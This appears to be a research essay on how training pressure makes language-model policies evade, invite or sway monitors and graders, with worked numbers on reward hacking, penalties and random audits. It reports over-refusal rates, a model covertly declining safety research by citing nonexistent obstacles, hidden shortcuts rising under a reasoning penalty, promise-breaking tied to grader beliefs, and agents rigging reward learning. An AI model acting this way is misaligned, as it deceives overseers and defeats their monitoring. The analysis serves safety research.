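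Retraining the model won't always reduce unnecessary refusals, because a separate classifier may be blocking the requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on one set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Older tests would have missed the problem, since current models refuse almost nothing on them. On FalseReject, a newer test, the models refused 15% to 45% of harmless prompts.

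Caution doesn't have to reduce performance on harmless requests this much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scores a model on 398 high-risk biology requests and 144 harmless ones together. Beam refused 62.9% of the requests related to catastrophic harm, more than most of the models tested, but let through over a third of those it should have refused. Its loss on the harmless requests was small.

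A user who gets an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes declined safety research without saying so, by dropping workable approaches or citing obstacles that didn't exist. The model completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety-research tasks, compared with 16% in tasks about measuring capabilities. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage and suspected that safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. One of OpenAI's graders had been scoring hidden refusals above open ones.

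## How optimisation games each response

A grader that scores hidden refusals above open ones trains a model to hide its refusals. Responses to flags can create similar incentives, because training reinforces whatever earns more after the pipeline has responded. A policy can exploit this in three ways:

- **Avoiding the flag:** the policy shifts towards bad answers that don't trigger it.
- **Inviting the flag:** the policy triggers it because the response pays better than doing the task.
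- **Swaying the answerer:** the policy influences the person or judge who decides flagged cases.

A policy can learn any of these behaviours without any information about the flag, as long as it occasionally behaves that way by chance and earns more reward when it does.

### Avoiding the flag

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's outputs are hacks and a flag catches 99% of them, so unflagged hacks make up 0.1% of all outputs. A penalty cancels the extra reward of every flagged hack, but each unflagged hack still receives 10β more reward than an honest answer.

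The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), so the weight of the unflagged hacks grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Their share of the trained policy's outputs is

0.001 · e^10 / (0.001 · e^10 + 0.999) = 22.0 / 23.0 = 96%

After training, flagged hacks fall to about 0.4% of outputs. The flag caught 99% of hacks before training and now catches less than 0.5%, although the flag itself has not changed. Its accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards.

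An advantage of 10β can be quite small. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, it is a reward difference of only 0.1. A better flag helps, but each tenfold cut in unflagged hacks offsets only 2.3β of extra reward:

| Unflagged hacks before training | After, 5β more reward | After, 10β more | After, 15β more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% | 99.97% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |
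| 0.001% | 0.15% | 18% | 97% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |

These are shares at the optimum, and a real run has to sample the hacks before it can reinforce them. At 256 answers per step, a hack with a probability of 0.1% appears about once every four steps, and one with a probability of one in a million about once every 3,900 steps. A short run might never produce the rarer hack.

The order of events in the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues fits this account. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first hacked in ways the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common.

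A penalty can also remove the evidence that a monitor relies on. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more results from the model's safety report. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common during the run. If hacks increased by that much, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The accident involved one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact figures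 may not carry over. But a developer who counted only open mentions of hacking would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

### Inviting the flag

A fallback or a deferral can pay better than the task itself. Suppose success is worth 1, the policy succeeds with probability q, and the fallback succeeds with probability e. If the pipeline credits the policy with the fallback's result and charges it a price k, triggering the flag pays when

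e − k > q

Suppose a policy succeeds 85% of the time and the fallback succeeds 90% of the time. If using the fallback carries no penalty, the policy gains by triggering the flag on every task. This is wasteful if each use of the fallback reduces the value to the developer by 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each use fixes the incentive, because the policy then gains from triggering the flag only when its own chance of success is below 70%, which is also when the developer would want to hand the task over.

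If the fallback penalty k is too high, it encourages the policy to avoid the flag. At k = 0.6, the policy gets more reward by attempting a task with a 35% chance of success than by using the fallback, even though the fallback would be worth 0.7 after subtracting its actual downside. If the flag depends on how confident an answer looks, training will favour answers that hide doubt.

Even the right penalty for triggering the flag can stop the policy from learning. At k = 0.2, a policy with a 30% chance of success gets a reward of 0.7 by triggering the flag. If its chance of success rises to 60%, it still gets 0.7, so training doesn't reward the improvement. Runaway refusal is an extreme case of this problem. Switching the fallback off on a random share of training tasks could preserve some incentive to improve.

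Deferral to a judge can have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues' pipeline scores the judge's verdicts as +2 or −2, so an answer that the judge prefers with probability w averages a gap of 4w − 2 after deferral. An answer that the preference model puts ahead by 0.4 therefore gains from a flag whenever w is above 0.6. Training could favour answers that are unfamiliar to the preference model but that the judge usually prefers. Scaling the judge's verdicts to the size of ordinary gaps would weaken this incentive.

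Screening and a tighter KL penalty can reduce the training pressure against bad answers. In the earlier screening example, each wrong program had an advantage of −0.71. If the monitor had flagged one of them, its advantage would have been zero, so training would not have pushed the policy away from it. Raising β on a flagged prompt likewise weakens the push away from a dangerous answer.

A penalty can also be too small to discourage the behaviour it targets. Jiang and colleagues gave a coding policy 1 point for passing the visible tests and subtracted λ times the monitor's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. A fully detected shortcut that passed the tests therefore received 1 − λ, while an honest failure received about 0. The table shows results for one of their settings, averaged over the first 120 training steps.

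| Penalty weight λ | Reward for a detected shortcut | Share of passing solutions that cheated | Share of attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At λ = 0.5, cheating that was caught still received more reward than an honest failure, and the penalty had almost no effect. At λ = 1, cheating fell to zero in the runs that Jiang and colleagues continued, but this took at least another 140 steps.

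### Swaying whoever answers

When a person's answer determines the reward, a policy can gain by changing the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In the paper's terms, the learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the world, so that asking only reveals it. The process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift the average reward function it expects to learn, for instance towards one that is easier to satisfy.

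An agent can still game its reward when it can't shift the average. Suppose a coin flip determines which colour the agent plays at chess, and it earns 1 if that colour wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for the other colour's wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

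Their main example is a small grid world based on a child asking a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money gives a reward of 10 if "banker" is correct, collecting a stethoscope gives 1 if "doctor" is correct, and each move subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks, it counts each career as half correct, so going straight to the money is worth 0.5 · 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

If the father says "banker" with probability p, asking him first is worth

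10p + (1 − p) − 0.3 = 9p + 0.7

The agent therefore asks him only if p is above 0.47. Its decision depends on whether it expects a convenient answer, and it may not ask even when it is certain the answer would be inconvenient.

Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct and compare this agent with one that learns only what the mother would say by default.

| What the parents say | What the influencing agent does | Reward it counts | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
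|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning rule counts only answers it has heard, so it walks over and asks her anyway. It would still ask if doing so reduced the reward by an extra point under both reward functions, because it would value asking at 8.5 and going straight to the money at 4.9.

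A medical system rewarded for approved answers could similarly consult the most lenient clinician, avoid asking when it expected a refusal, or describe the patient so as to make approval more likely. The developer can remove some of this influence by having separate code decide when to ask, choose the clinician and supply the patient's record.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, the agent could maximise the reward that someone would have written down in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that about what the person would have written.

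The drawback is that someone has to specify the question and the default precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A developer who wants to correct the reward whenever a flag fires therefore has to accept some risk that the agent will influence that process.

### When a model tracks its grader

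The examples of avoidance above don't require a policy to understand how its developer scores it, but capable models can reason about their graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each further on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

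Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. For a checkpoint from late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other 9%. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

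The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the large gap came mostly from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. That belief made the model much more honest, which suggests that it might stop being honest if the grader changed.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership grew during training, although the increase was small or uncertain on some. Training a model to hack also strengthened the tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference in one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, while in Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15.

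A policy like this could change its behaviour as soon as it learned about a new flag, without many updates to find the gaps. Ordinary training may not remove this tendency, because a policy that correctly predicts the grader earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend.

Tests can miss the problem if they don't vary the cues that suggest a response will be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained a Claude model on tasks with exploitable grading. The model still refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

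### Keeping a flag out of training

If a flag never affects the reward, training does not directly favour answers that evade it. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, but uses what they find to fix weaknesses in its training tasks.

The best evidence for this approach is an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues used a simple text classifier as the penalty. At first, the classifier scored a shortcut above an honest solution 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, and 46% of passing solutions in training were cheats. A probe that read the model's activations but was not used in that run still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

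Keeping a flag out of training doesn't guarantee this result. In the study by Wong and colleagues, judges not used in training lost almost as much accuracy as the one that was. Those judges all read the same text, whereas the probe used a different kind of evidence from the text classifier. A held-out flag is therefore probably more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence from the flags used in training.

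Holding a flag out of training means it doesn't discourage hacking by itself, so the developer has to stop the run or fix the task when the flag fires. Using the flag to choose between finished runs also selects somewhat for hacking it misses. If 70% of runs hack in a way the flag catches, 5% hack in a way it misses and 25% are clean, discarding the flagged runs raises the share with undetected hacking from 5% to 17%. This selection is much milder than the selection within a training run, but repeating it many times will gradually make the flag less reliable.

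### Retraining the flag

A developer can instead update the flag as the policy changes. This requires new labels in each round, including for answers the current flag missed. Labels from earlier runs help only partly. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on such labels, and it still drifted in new runs.

Repeated updates may not remove every blind spot either. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots. If a developer collects new labels only for flagged answers, the retrained flag will probably keep missing the same hacks.

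### Random audits

In a random audit, people check a small sample of answers, whether or not their reward estimates were flagged. The pipeline picks the sample after the policy has written its answers, so the policy can't affect which answers are checked or who checks them. The policy can still learn to write answers that mislead the auditors.

Audits become more effective as a hack spreads. Suppose unflagged hacks start at 0.1% of outputs, as in the selection example, and training steadily raises their odds. If people check 100 random answers and recognise every hack, the chance of finding at least one is:

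| Increase in the odds of an unflagged hack | Share of outputs | Chance of finding one in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10% |
| × 7.4 | 0.7% | 52% |
| × 55 | 5.2% | 99.5% |
| × 22,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |

Regular audits would therefore probably catch the hack well before it became dominant. At 25 ratings an hour, the rate in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an audit of 100 checks takes about four hours. Auditing every 10 steps of a 400-step run would take 160 hours, or several times that if each answer needed more than one rater.

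Audits work less well as a deterrent. In the coding environment, a hack earns 3 more than an honest failure. If people audit 2% of answers, the penalty for a caught hack has to exceed 150 for hacking to earn less on average than failing honestly. GRPO's normalisation removes most of the effect of a penalty that large, as it did with the penalty for wrong answers. In a group of 16 answers, one caught hack gets an advantage of about −3.9 whether the penalty is 150 or 15,000. If half the answers are hacks and half are honest failures, a hack's average advantage is still about +0.8. A pipeline that relies on rare, heavy penalties would need a training method without this normalisation.

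There seem to be no published tests of sparse random audits in language-model training. The nearest evidence comes from Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors, whose random mistakes gave the policy no pattern to exploit. Those monitors checked every answer, so their success suggests that unpredictability helps but doesn't show that checking 2% of answers would be enough.
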